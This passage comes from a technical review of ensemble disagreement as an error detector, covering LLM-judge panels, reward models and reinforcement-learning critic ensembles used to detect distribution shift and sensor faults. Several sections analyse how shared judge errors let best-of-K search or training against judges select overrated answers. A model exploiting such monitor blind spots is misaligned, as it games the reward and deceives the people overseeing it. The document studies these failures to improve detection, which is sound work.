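Here q is the answer's true quality. The offset bⱼ is how much too high or too low member j scores every answer to this prompt. The error eⱼ varies between answers and averages to zero over the answers the system might produce. Offsets that differ between members add to the disagreement, but they don't affect which answer gets the highest average score, because they shift every answer's average equally. The formulas below assume that calibration has removed these differences.

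Each member's error has a part shared by all members and an individual part. If all the judges overrate long answers, the extra points they all give a long answer are shared error, while one judge's misreading of a table is individual error. Averaging reduces individual errors because they partly cancel, but it does not reduce shared error. Disagreement depends only on the individual part.

Suppose there are J members, each with error variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is r. The variance of the average's error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

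Variance of the average's error = (Js² + J(J − 1)rs²) / J² = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

The expected disagreement then follows from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend it to other measures of error. For squared error it is

(error of the average)² = mean squared error of the members − variance of the members' estimates

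At the half-open door, the robot's five critics gave estimates of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15, which have a mean of 9 and a variance of 10. The squared error of the mean equals the critics' mean squared error minus this variance. If the true value is 10, the result is 11 − 10 = 1. If the true value is 20, it is 131 − 10 = 121. The disagreement is 10 in both cases, although the mean is off by 1 in the first and by 11 in the second.

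Since the members' mean squared error is s² in expectation, the expected disagreement is whatever remains after subtracting the variance of the average's error:

Expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J

With five members and s = 1, the two quantities always add up to 1:

| Error correlation r | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
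| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the errors in an ensemble's estimates are more correlated, the estimates disagree less and their average is less reliable. An ensemble with independent errors disagrees five times as much as one whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, but its average has less than a quarter of the error variance.

This comparison holds the size of the members' errors, s, fixed, but s usually grows when a robot drives into an unfamiliar lobby. If s doubles and r stays at 0.8, the variance of the average's error rises from 0.84 to 3.36 and the disagreement from 0.16 to 0.64, so an alarm calibrated on that ensemble has a good chance of going off. Disagreement works as an error detector when errors grow without becoming much more correlated. It can fail when the correlation rises too, as may have happened on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where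 the prediction error grew and the disagreement shrank. One ensemble's score also means little next to another's, because a disagreement of 0.64 is a sign of trouble here but would be below normal for five members with independent errors.

### The effective number of members

The same formula gives the *effective number of members*, which is how many members with independent errors would produce an average as reliable as the one in use:

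Effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Averaging five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.19 independent members. Adding more hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which gives a limit of 1.25 here. Going from five members to a hundred lowers the variance of the average's error only from 0.84 to 0.802 times that of a single member. The larger ensemble gives a less noisy disagreement score, but the score still measures only the error that members don't share.

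The formula comes from survey sampling, where Kish used it in 1965 to account for respondents who resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to a panel of language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim do the same in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and calculate that an average error correlation of 0.21 makes ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the ten. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes averages of standardised errors, and gives the variance ratio for raw errors only if all members have the same error variance. An average correlation also does not show how correlation varies among members. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a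 small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Perhaps some statistic other than the variance could find shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the scores can do so without further assumptions. The proof takes three steps:

1. For each answer a, choose any amount h(a), positive for some answers and negative for others, so that it averages zero.
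2. Add h(a) to the answer's true quality and subtract it from every member's error. Each score is the sum of quality, offset and error, so h(a) cancels and every score stays the same.
3. The average's error on each answer has now changed by h(a), but anything calculated from the scores has the same value as before. No such calculation can distinguish the two situations.

For example, suppose three judges score two answers:

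| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' scores | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 6, 5 |
| True quality, case 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Judges' errors, case 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| True quality, case 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Judges' errors, case 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −2, −3, −4 |

In case 1, the average scores are exactly right and A is the better answer. In case 2, all three judges overrate A and underrate B, so B is better. The variance of the scores is 0.67 for both answers in both cases. Even with a hundred judges, we could not tell which answer is better, because all hundred could be wrong in the same way.

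The result limits what the scores can establish by themselves. We can get around it either by assuming something about how the scores arise or by measuring quality outside the ensemble.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) take the first route in *CARE*. They assume that several hidden factors produce the scores. One factor is quality, and the others are influences such as a preference for long answers. If few judges depend directly on one another, and the factors affect the judges in sufficiently distinct patterns, the method can separate the factors without any correct answers. It must then identify which factor is quality, and by default it picks the one that accounts for most of the variation the judges share. Where that assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking it against a small set of human ratings.

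They report up to 26.8% less error than existing ways of combining judges across twelve benchmarks, so the assumption is often good enough to be useful. But it is least safe when all the judges share a strong bias, which is when an alarm is most needed. For example, if length influences all the judges more strongly than quality does, the method will treat length as quality.

### Shared error in practice

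In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models simulate how people in twelve countries would answer 60 survey questions, then compared their estimates with real survey results. This outside measure made it possible to remove part of the models' shared error and see what happened to their disagreement. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six.

Zerhoudi then used seven of the countries to estimate how far the models' average was typically off for each answer option, and subtracted that amount from the models' estimates for the other five. The mean error for those five fell by a third, from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement scores, which an alarm would monitor, did not change because the correction moved every model's estimate by the same amount.

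In the same study, disagreement was better at detecting bad estimates of the *difference* between two countries (AUROC 0.87) than bad estimates for a single country (0.71), where "bad" meant off by more than ten percentage points. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's. Something similar should apply to a robot that only has to choose between two actions, because an error that raises both values equally does not change the choice. Cancellation was incomplete, however. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of bad estimates among those the data could classify fell from 63.7% to 54.8%.

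Models can make the same errors even without a common prejudice. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. Regularisation, which discourages networks from fitting overly complicated functions, made all the members flatten the oscillations in the same way, so they disagreed little there even though they were clearly wrong. The networks also estimated how noisy the data were, and in that region, which had hardly any noise, their estimates included much of their own error.

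A second source of shared error is the training data. Members of a deep ensemble usually train on the same dataset, so an unrepresentative dataset skews all their predictions. To measure this effect, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across all these networks than within an ordinary ten-member ensemble. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated this variation.

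Jiménez and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat the spread as a lower bound on uncertainty and check separately for bias on held-out data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) agrees in part, proving that a model whose epistemic uncertainty is calibrated cannot also encode bias in its spread. But it disputes their broader pessimism, arguing that calibrated models can be trusted locally. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because establishing calibration requires evidence about true outcomes, and an engineer who has that evidence for the situation at hand is no longer relying on disagreement alone.

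### How search exploits shared error

Shared error does more damage when a system searches for high scores. A common method, *best-of-K*, generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judges. That answer may be good, or the judges may have overrated it. As K grows, it becomes more likely that at least one candidate is greatly overrated.

Let v be the variance of the average's error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected amount by which the selected answer's score overstates its quality is at most

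b̄ + √(2v · ln K)

where b̄ is the average offset. This assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian distribution with variance v. With 32 candidates and the five-member ensemble from the table, the second term is 1.18 when the errors are independent and 2.41 when their correlation is 0.8. The growth with K is slow. Doubling the term requires raising K to the fourth power, for example from 10 candidates to 10,000.

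A related bound limits how much quality is lost when the search selects the wrong candidate. The search selects the answer with the highest sum of quality and error, so a better answer can exceed it in quality by at most the difference in their errors. The offset is the same for both answers and cancels in that difference. The expected loss is therefore at most 2√(2v · ln K).

Disagreement need not rise during such a search. If the errors are Gaussian, have equal variances and correlations, and do not depend on quality, then the spread of the scores around their average is statistically independent of that average. Selecting for a high average then does not change the expected disagreement, however large K becomes. Real searches often raise it, as in Bohlinger and Peters's robot designs, because they also lead to unfamiliar inputs on which individual errors grow. A search that finds overrated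 answers among familiar ones can go undetected.

The bounds still hold if each new candidate depends on earlier scores, provided that the errors, given everything that has happened so far, continue to average zero and keep the same tails. Afrin and Shihab point out that repeatedly training a model against its judges can break this condition, because training may move the model towards answers for which the judges' calibration no longer holds.

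### Tests on real judges

Afrin and Shihab first simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. No average exceeded its bound, but the bounds were loose. The loss of quality from choosing the wrong candidate never exceeded 12% of the theoretical maximum. The simulation drew its errors from the distribution the theory assumes, so it tests the calculations, not whether real judges' errors follow that distribution.

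In their test with real judges, Afrin and Shihab used up to five reward models from three model families to score answers generated by small language models. A panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 candidate answers, going from one judge to the panel reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one panel of four and compared it with one particular judge, so some of the improvement may come from which judges were added rather than how many.

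A second experiment removed that problem by testing all 31 panels that five judges can form. The task was school-level maths problems, whose answers a program can check. The full panel chose a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, compared with about 7% for single judges on average, and it overestimated its chosen answers less. But about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, and the panel failed to choose one for most of those problems. None of the five alternatives to a plain average, including CARE and a penalty for disagreement, chose reliably better answers. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the results might differ with stronger generators.

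Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose training prompts for a language model. Over three training runs, an outside judge scored the resulting models 0.023 higher on average than models trained on randomly chosen prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the method helps.

### Measuring quality from outside

An outside measure has its own errors. Suppose engineers estimate each judge's error by subtracting the score of a stronger judge outside the ensemble. If the stronger judge rates an answer one point too low, every member's estimated error rises by one point, which looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance τ² in the outside judge adds τ² to the apparent variance of the error in the ensemble's average score but does not change the disagreement among its members. In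 a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, an outside judge with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626.

The engineer can correct this with two outside measures by calculating the average's error against each and taking the covariance of the two results. Noise that affects only one measure cancels out on average, and the same simulation then gave 0.623. The correction requires the two measures to have independent errors, which is much more plausible for an answer-checking program paired with a language model than for two language models. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and there was no objective answer to show which.

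Reliable outside measurement can also take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab designed a certificate that turns measured errors into a guaranteed limit on how much a search can overstate quality, and tested it on 80 pairs of answers to the maths problems. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful certificate would need around 100,000 pairs.

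### Yes-or-no judgements

Many monitors give verdicts instead of numbers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse two models that each accept or reject a claim. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is r, then the rate of *false agreement*, in which both accept the same false claim, is

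False agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the better model cannot share more errors than it makes. The share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes is

Share exposed = 1 − false agreement / min(p₁, p₂)

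Suppose the models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better model accepts 50:

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 0% |

The maximum correlation is 0.69 rather than 1 because the models have different error rates. At that maximum, the weaker model makes every error that the better one does, so it provides no check on the better model. The two would still disagree on 50 false claims, but the better model would be right about all of them.

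When both models have the same error rate p, the share of errors that disagreement exposes simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.3, halving both error rates from 10% to 5% raises this share from 63% to 66.5%. More accurate models make fewer errors, so fewer go undetected, but disagreement catches almost the same proportion of those that remain. Catching a much larger proportion requires a lower correlation.

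If two models both accept a claim and reject its opposite, their verdicts are the same whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of this kind of shared error cannot be estimated from unlabelled verdicts. Some other shared errors can be detected without labels, such as when both models accept a claim and its opposite.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, the pairwise correlations between errors do not determine how often all the models are wrong together. For example, suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on ten, as independent errors would predict. All three models are wrong together on ten questions if those ten are the same for every pair, and on none if each pair has its own separate ten, but the error rates and pairwise correlations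 are the same in both cases.

In Chen's explanation of how shared errors can matter in large committees, all the models get the same few questions wrong and err independently on the rest. If those shared failures make up 2% of questions and each model has an 8% error rate on the others, the correlation between any two models is only 0.19, and ten models have an effective number of 3.7. But the committee is still unanimously wrong on at least 2% of questions, however many models it has. Chen therefore recommends measuring the rate of unanimous error directly, on questions with known answers.

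## Value-function ensembles as detectors of distribution shift

Critics can acquire shared errors during training. Each critic trains towards a target that includes an estimate of the next state's value, which can come from the critic itself or from the whole ensemble. This choice affects what disagreement between the critics measures.

### Common and separate targets

Engineers train an ensemble of critics on recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They draw a small random batch of steps, adjust the critics so that their estimates move towards the targets, and may repeat this a million times.

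Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for a step along a corridor, the discount factor is 0.9, and three critics value the next state at 6, 8 and 10. If each critic learns from its own estimate, their targets for the current state are 6.4, 8.2 and 10. The standard deviation across critics falls only from 1.63 to 1.47, so most of the disagreement carries over. If all three learn from their average instead, they share a target of 8.2, and training removes the disagreement at the current state.

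When each critic has its own target, disagreement about a later state shrinks by a factor of γ for each step back. At γ = 0.99, about 60% of it remains 50 steps earlier, provided that every route leads to the uncertain state. An alarm could therefore go off long before a robot reached an unfamiliar staircase. If the critics shared a target, their disagreement would behave much like the prediction error in random network distillation and give little warning until the robot got there.

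Critics trained on a common target also learn its errors. If the average is 3 too high, every critic learns the same overestimate, and their disagreement doesn't change. This matters when reusing a robot's existing critics to detect anomalies. For example, TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, trains two critics on a common target that uses the lower of their two estimates.

### Unfamiliar positions

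In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues had an early success with value ensembles. They gave a Q-value network ten heads on two shared layers, following the design of Osband and colleagues, and tested it on two tasks. In the first, an agent crossed a 12-by-4 grid from a start area in the left room to a goal area in the right room. After training, they moved the start area to the right and the goal area to the left, one column at a time. In the second, they trained a simulated lunar lander with its landing pad in the upper left of the scene, then moved the pad in stages towards the lower right.

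They measured detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On the grid, the ensembles scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a shift of five columns. On the lander, an ensemble with random priors scored best, at 0.903. Concrete dropout did far worse, scoring between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the lander. Larger changes did not make it more reliable.

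The score of 0.674 is barely above the 0.667 that a detector flagging every step would get if the test contained equal numbers of normal and altered steps. The labels partly explain this. After a shift of one column, four of the five possible start columns and four of the five goal columns had also appeared in training, so about 64% of the episodes labeled anomalous had an ordinary start and goal. After a shift of five columns there was no overlap, and the ensembles performed best.

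In both tasks, the critics' input showed the change directly. The grid agent received a map with the goal marked on it, and Sedlmeier and colleagues added the pad's position to the lander's usual readings. The agents also received less reward as the changes grew, so novelty and failure increased together. A change in gravity would be a harder test because it might not appear in the input.

### Changed physics and the best of many results

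In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, then tested how well the spread of the Q-values detected changes to the environment. They altered gravity, the pole, the cart or the pushing force by factors of up to ten. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's mean AUROC over five trials was 0.883. One of those trials reached 0.993, the best ensemble result in the study, while the other four scored between 0.826 and 0.870. At ten times normal gravity, the mean was 0.772.

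Reporting only the best result overstates a method's performance, even if the trials differ only by chance. The highest of five draws from a Gaussian distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here was 0.064, so picking the best trial adds about 0.07 by chance. Picking the best of the 90 variants the benchmark lists for this task adds more. An engineer who installs an alarm can't make either choice, because they have one trained ensemble and don't control which change occurs.

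The averages also weaken the case that ensembles were the best method. DropConnect, which switches off random connections in a single network, averaged 0.880 with the same long pole. The ensemble's main advantage there was that its results varied less between trials.

On the pendulum swing-up task, dropout scored higher than the ensemble, both at best (0.727 against 0.619) and on average (0.61 to 0.68 against roughly 0.57 to 0.60). But the results are for different changes to the task. The ensemble's are for a very short or very light pendulum, and dropout's are for strong gravity or a long or heavy pendulum. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors only on variants where the trained agent failed, and the agents probably failed on different ones. It is also unclear what the detectors compared on this task, because the paper plots "action values", which could mean Q-values or the torques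 the agents chose.

Because the tests cover only failures, they also would not penalize an alarm that went off for every unfamiliar pole, including poles the agent could balance.

### Ensembles that predict the next state

Two studies from 2026 offer more systematic evidence, but it bears only indirectly on critics because their ensembles predict the next state, not a value. The studies are still useful because they compare disagreement with the simple alternative of waiting one step and checking whether the prediction was right.

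In OOD-RL-Bench, where disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.720, Mittag and colleagues found that its usefulness depended heavily on the fault. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps, it flagged 6% of normal steps for the easiest fault and 94% for the hardest. An uninformative detector would flag about 95%. The best detector, with an average of 0.874, was a *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model*, or PEDM. Each of its members makes several random guesses at the next state, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest guess:

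score = min ‖actual next state − guess‖²

PEDM therefore compares the members' predictions with what happened, while disagreement measures only how much the predictions differ from one another. If every member predicts a slow descent and the lander falls quickly, PEDM gives a high score even though the members agree.

That benchmark used one task and one trained policy. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* to six simulated tasks, fifteen detectors and ten separately trained policies per task. Before running any detector, they checked which faults had effects that grew reliably with severity. Four did in every task: noisy readings, zeroed readings, a sudden shift in the range of the readings, and an actuator that repeats old commands or stops responding to new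 ones.

On those four, disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.864 and ranked ninth. A single next-state model, with its prediction error as the anomaly score, reached 0.911, and PEDM reached 0.917. When set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, disagreement also flagged 34.5% of normal ones, compared with 24% for the single model. Disagreement's AUROC was almost the same as the 0.861 of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and reproduces unusual ones less accurately. This similarity fits the idea that disagreement mostly measures how unfamiliar the input is.

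Mittag and colleagues also report faults that passed the check only in some tasks. Disagreement was close to chance on most of those that changed how the lander moved, or how Acrobot did, a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself up. It did no better when the lander's readings arrived late:

| Task and fault | Disagreement | One model's prediction error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, every movement exaggerated | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
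| Lander, exaggeration that grows slowly | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 |
| Lander, delayed readings | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 |
| Acrobot, every movement exaggerated | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot, exaggeration that grows slowly | 0.563 | 0.798 | 0.894 |
| Acrobot, weaker movements after one action | 0.512 | 0.565 | 0.622 |

An average score depends heavily on which faults it includes. On the lander, disagreement averaged 0.829 over the four common faults and 0.562 over the other four that qualified.

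A simplified version of the video game Breakout was an exception. When the fault exaggerated every movement, disagreement scored 0.843, slightly better than one model's prediction error and well above PEDM's 0.727. In that task the simulation applied the fault through the observations, so the inputs themselves probably looked strange.

### The irreversibility score

The detector that gives the six-task study its title trains two models on normal data. A forward model predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a, and a backward model recovers the current state from the next one. The score starts from the difference between the log-probabilities that they assign to an observed step:

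i = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a)

Some normal steps, such as a foot striking the ground, are hard to predict. If they are equally hard in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out in the subtraction. The detector then measures how many standard deviations i lies from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages this over the last 20 steps.

It had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen, at 0.958, but the backward model appears to have contributed nothing. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC 0.002 higher, which is within the noise, and raised an alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. In their tests, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and calibrating for each point in the episode added 0.009.

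Disagreement had neither of these aids, so the gap between 0.864 and 0.958 exaggerates its weakness. The single model's raw prediction error, at 0.911, is a fairer comparison. Calibrating for each point in the episode may also matter less for disagreement, which showed no significant drift in the larger study, although it had drifted upwards during normal flights in OOD-RL-Bench.

Another of their findings might help disagreement alarms. On Breakout, the difference i was nearly useless when only high values or only low values counted as suspicious, with AUROCs of 0.491 and 0.548. When both counted, the AUROC was 0.922. Disagreement alarms normally react only to high scores, but disagreement decreased on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. An alarm that also reacted to unusually low disagreement might have detected the change, though neither 2026 benchmark tests one.

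### Why critics miss some changes and overreact to others

A critic normally takes only the state and action as input, so once training ends, the critics' disagreement about any given pair is fixed, even if the environment's dynamics change. If a robot's wheels lose their grip in a familiar corridor, the critics will disagree there exactly as much as before. Their disagreement can rise only when the loss of grip carries the robot into unfamiliar states, and by then it may already be sliding.

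This probably explains why the critics did fairly well on the altered cart and pole. The changes were large enough to make the agent fail, and a failing agent soon reaches unusual states. Small changes are harder to detect, even for a method like PEDM that checks its predictions. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues made the lander's movements 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when they made them 2.2 times as large as normal.

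PEDM's approach does not fully work for critics, because one step shows the next state but not the correct value. An engineer can compare a critic's estimate with the next reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, and a large gap would be suspicious. This is only a partial check, because both sides of the comparison rely on the critic's own estimates.

Critics may also agree because their estimates have reached a ceiling. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step a pole stays up, with γ = 0.99. The value of balancing it forever is about 100, and good critics will assign a value close to that to nearly every state seen in training. If the pole then becomes so heavy that it will fall within 20 steps, the correct value is at most about 18. The critics may all still output 100, with almost no disagreement and an error of more than 80.

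Severe changes can produce less disagreement than moderate ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also trained agents to play the video game Pong and then degraded the images. The ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as motion blur increased, and from 0.823 to 0.634 as the images became more coarsely pixelated. They do not explain the drop, but heavy distortion may have removed the details that the members had interpreted differently.

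In other cases, critics disagree about something that makes no difference. A repainted corridor may be unfamiliar to every critic and still be safe. Critics may also disagree about how good a situation is while agreeing on what to do. If five critics value driving forward at 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and each values stopping at 3 less, all five rank driving forward higher. An alarm based on the spread of the values would trigger, but one based on the spread of the differences between actions would not.

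### Guaranteeing detection through transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, make a similar distinction. An agent may be in a state that it rarely met in training or whose outcome is largely random. Alternatively, the environment may have changed, so that the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else. They compare an alarm on value uncertainty with an alarm on improbable transitions, and say which cases should count as anomalies:

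| Value uncertainty | Observed transition | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Improbable | Anomaly |
| High | Probable | Normal |
| Low | Improbable | Anomaly |
| Low | Probable | Normal |

In the slippery corridor, the transition is improbable but value uncertainty is low because the critics still agree. The opposite case, a probable transition with high uncertainty, is more debatable. Prashant and colleagues explain that uncertainty about a later step has spread back to the present one, as it does when critics learn from separate targets. They label this early warning a false alarm. That makes sense if the aim is to detect whether the current transition is unusual, but a robot heading for an unfamiliar staircase would benefit from the warning while it can still turn round.

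Their own detector consists of five *conditional variational autoencoders*. Each compresses the next state and reconstructs it with the help of the current state, and the detector flags an anomaly only if all five reconstruct it badly. They tested it on four simulated control tasks, with 2,000 episodes each. Among other methods, they compared it with a version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' framework that estimated value uncertainty by dropout instead of an ensemble. For unfamiliar states, that version had AUROCs of 0.755 to 0.877, and the new detector had 0.771 to 0.936. For changed physics, the dropout version had only 0.376 to 0.669, compared with 0.696 to 0.860 for the new detector.

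The competing method's results are what we would expect if value uncertainty mainly reflects unfamiliar states. But a second value-based method, which used DropConnect, did slightly better on changed physics than on unfamiliar states in three of the four tasks. Neither method was a true ensemble, so the experiment does not show how separately trained critics would have done.

The guarantee in the title is weaker than it sounds. Prashant and colleagues say their method guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ for a user-chosen δ. It sets the threshold at the δ-quantile of reconstruction errors from normal steps, so with δ = 5%, 95% of normal errors exceed it. Errors on anomalous steps will exceed it as often only if they tend to be at least as large as normal ones, which calibration on normal data cannot establish.

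Such a low threshold causes many false alarms. All five networks would exceed it on about 77% of normal steps if their errors were independent, and on up to 95% if the errors rose and fell together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to a high false positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce it. But requiring all five to agree also makes it easier to miss an anomaly, so the 95% figure for one network does not automatically apply to the group. The AUROCs that Prashant and colleagues report do not depend on the threshold.

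### Training critics to disagree

Ordinary critics disagree on unfamiliar inputs only because training has not removed all of their random differences. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* proposes a method, UARL, that creates disagreement deliberately. *Domain randomisation* means training a robot in a simulator whose masses, friction and other properties vary, in the hope that the real world's properties fall within the simulated range. UARL uses disagreement to judge whether that range is wide enough.

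Its critics predict values, and each learns from its own target. On data from the current range, they train in the usual way. On data from a slightly wider range, which the paper calls repulsive, UARL adds a penalty for each critic i:

penalty = λ · exp(−(Qᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2δ²)

yᵢ is the critic's own target, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and δ sets the distance from the target over which it applies. The penalty is largest when the critic matches its target, so training pushes the estimate away from it. At the paper's setting of δ = 0.01, the penalty drops to about 1% of its maximum once the estimate is 0.03 from the target. The formula doesn't push the critics apart. If they all moved up by the same amount, the penalty would fall just as much and they would still agree, so the method relies on their random differences to move them in different directions.

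The main detection test used a simulated four-legged robot whose mass rose to five and then ten times the original. UARL's critics separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at all three stages. EDAC, an earlier method that also trains critics to be diverse, separated them clearly after the first expansion of the range but rarely after the second. The paper presents these results as curves of variance over 100 runs, not as AUROCs, so one can't rank them against the other studies. It also describes the threshold inconsistently, as a 95% limit in one passage and in another as the 5th percentile of normal variances, which would flag nearly every normal run.

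The theoretical argument for the method has a gap. A proposition in the paper sets a lower bound on the difference between the correct value functions before and after a change in physics, and the paper concludes from this that the ensemble's variance will reliably detect the change. But the bound shows only that the old critics are now wrong, not that they disagree, since they could all be wrong by the same amount.

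UARL has, however, worked on a real robot, the four-legged ANYmal-D. The researchers trained a new policy in simulation, varying the mass of the robot's body by up to 1 kg either way. They then checked it against ten runs recorded on the real robot under an existing safe policy. The critics' variance on these runs was above the threshold, so UARL rejected the new policy. After further training with variations of up to 3 kg either way, the variance fell below the threshold. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and polished terrazzo with a 3 kg load, in 60-second trials, without a failure.

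The paper says that the rejection was correct, but the trials used the approved policy, so they do not show that the rejected one would have failed. The simulations provide more direct evidence. Over three stages of training, the policies earned more reward in the target environment as the critics' variance fell. However, further training could have caused both trends, and three stages are not many. UARL also needs recordings from the place where the robot will work, so it is a test to run before deployment, whereas an alarm has to deal with changes that nobody has recorded.

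### Disagreement as a training penalty

Many reinforcement-learning systems use disagreement between critics to make training more cautious, without ever raising an alarm. In a recent example, Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, train all the critics on the common target

y = r + γ(Q_min − ασ)

where Q_min is the lowest estimate for the next state, σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and α sets the size of the penalty. In the corridor example, with estimates of 6, 8 and 10 and α = 0.2, the target is about 6.1. Without the penalty it would be 6.4, and with a plain average 8.2. Doubt about the next state thus lowers the value of the current one but does not make the critics disagree about it. The robot may learn to avoid the corridor, yet an alarm on the critics' disagreement would stay quiet there.

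On six simulated movement tasks, the penalty raised the average reward by 18.5% when added to TD3 and by 18.8% when added to another standard algorithm, SAC. These figures are for the best of four values of α, and Soffair and Katz report averages of the best scores over five runs, so the figures are somewhat inflated, as is the best AUROC on the cart and pole. With only two critics, as in TD3, taking the minimum already adjusts caution to how much the critics agree, which is the purpose Soffair and Katz give for the penalty. The minimum lies below the average by half the gap between the critics, and the penalty, which is also proportional to that gap, lowers the estimate further.

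A penalty can also work with a much cruder signal than an alarm needs, because it has no threshold and penalising a good action unnecessarily only slightly reduces reward during training, whereas a false alarm stops the robot. The simulated tests in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* included PBRL and RORL, which use ensembles of critics to penalise unfamiliar actions. Both were designed to make policies more robust, but the variance among their critics did not reliably distinguish familiar robot masses from unfamiliar ones.

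## Sensor faults: when every model reads the same bad input

The critics in a value ensemble usually receive readings from the same sensors. If one sensor fails, every critic evaluates the same false input, and their disagreement can reveal the failure only if that input is unlike their training data.

Suppose the delivery robot has a range sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. A wall is 1 metre away, and the correct value of driving forward is 2. A fault makes the sensor report 4 metres, where the correct value would be 8. The five critics estimate 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. Their average is 6 too high, but their variance is 0.004, the same as in the familiar corridor.

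A short calculation shows where the agreement comes from. Let V(x) be the correct value when the true reading is x, and let Vₖ be critic k's estimate. If the sensor reports z instead of x, critic k's error is

Vₖ(z) − V(x) = [Vₖ(z) − V(z)] + [V(z) − V(x)]

The first bracket is the critic's ordinary error at the reading it received, and it differs between critics. The second is the difference in value between the false reading and the true one. This difference is the same for every critic, so it does not affect their disagreement. In the example, the second bracket is 6, while the first is never larger than 0.1. Disagreement rises only if z lies where training data were sparse.

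### Four faults

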